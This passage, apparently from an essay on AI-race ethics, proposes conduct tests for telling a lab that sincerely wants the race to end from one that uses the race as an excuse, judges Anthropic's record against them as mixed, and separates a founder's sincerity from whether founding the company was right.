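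Conduct can help distinguish such a company from one that uses the race as an excuse. A company that wants the race to end will support a specific bill that binds it as well as its rivals, and won't pay lobbyists to stop the bill. It will take precautions that don't set it back against its rivals, such as monitoring its own research models, before an accident forces it to. It will say in advance what would make it slow down, and slow down when that happens. It will also avoid commitments that make stopping harder, or at least not later describe them as outside its control.

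Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. It delayed a training run in November 2026 without an incident forcing it to, but it had also withdrawn its promise to pause and agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

Sincere opponents of the race may still have made it worse by joining. Glover warns against confusing judgments of people with judgments of their actions, since admirable people sometimes act wrongly. A founder's sincerity affects how much blame he deserves, but whether he should have started the company depends on how much it sped up its competitors.
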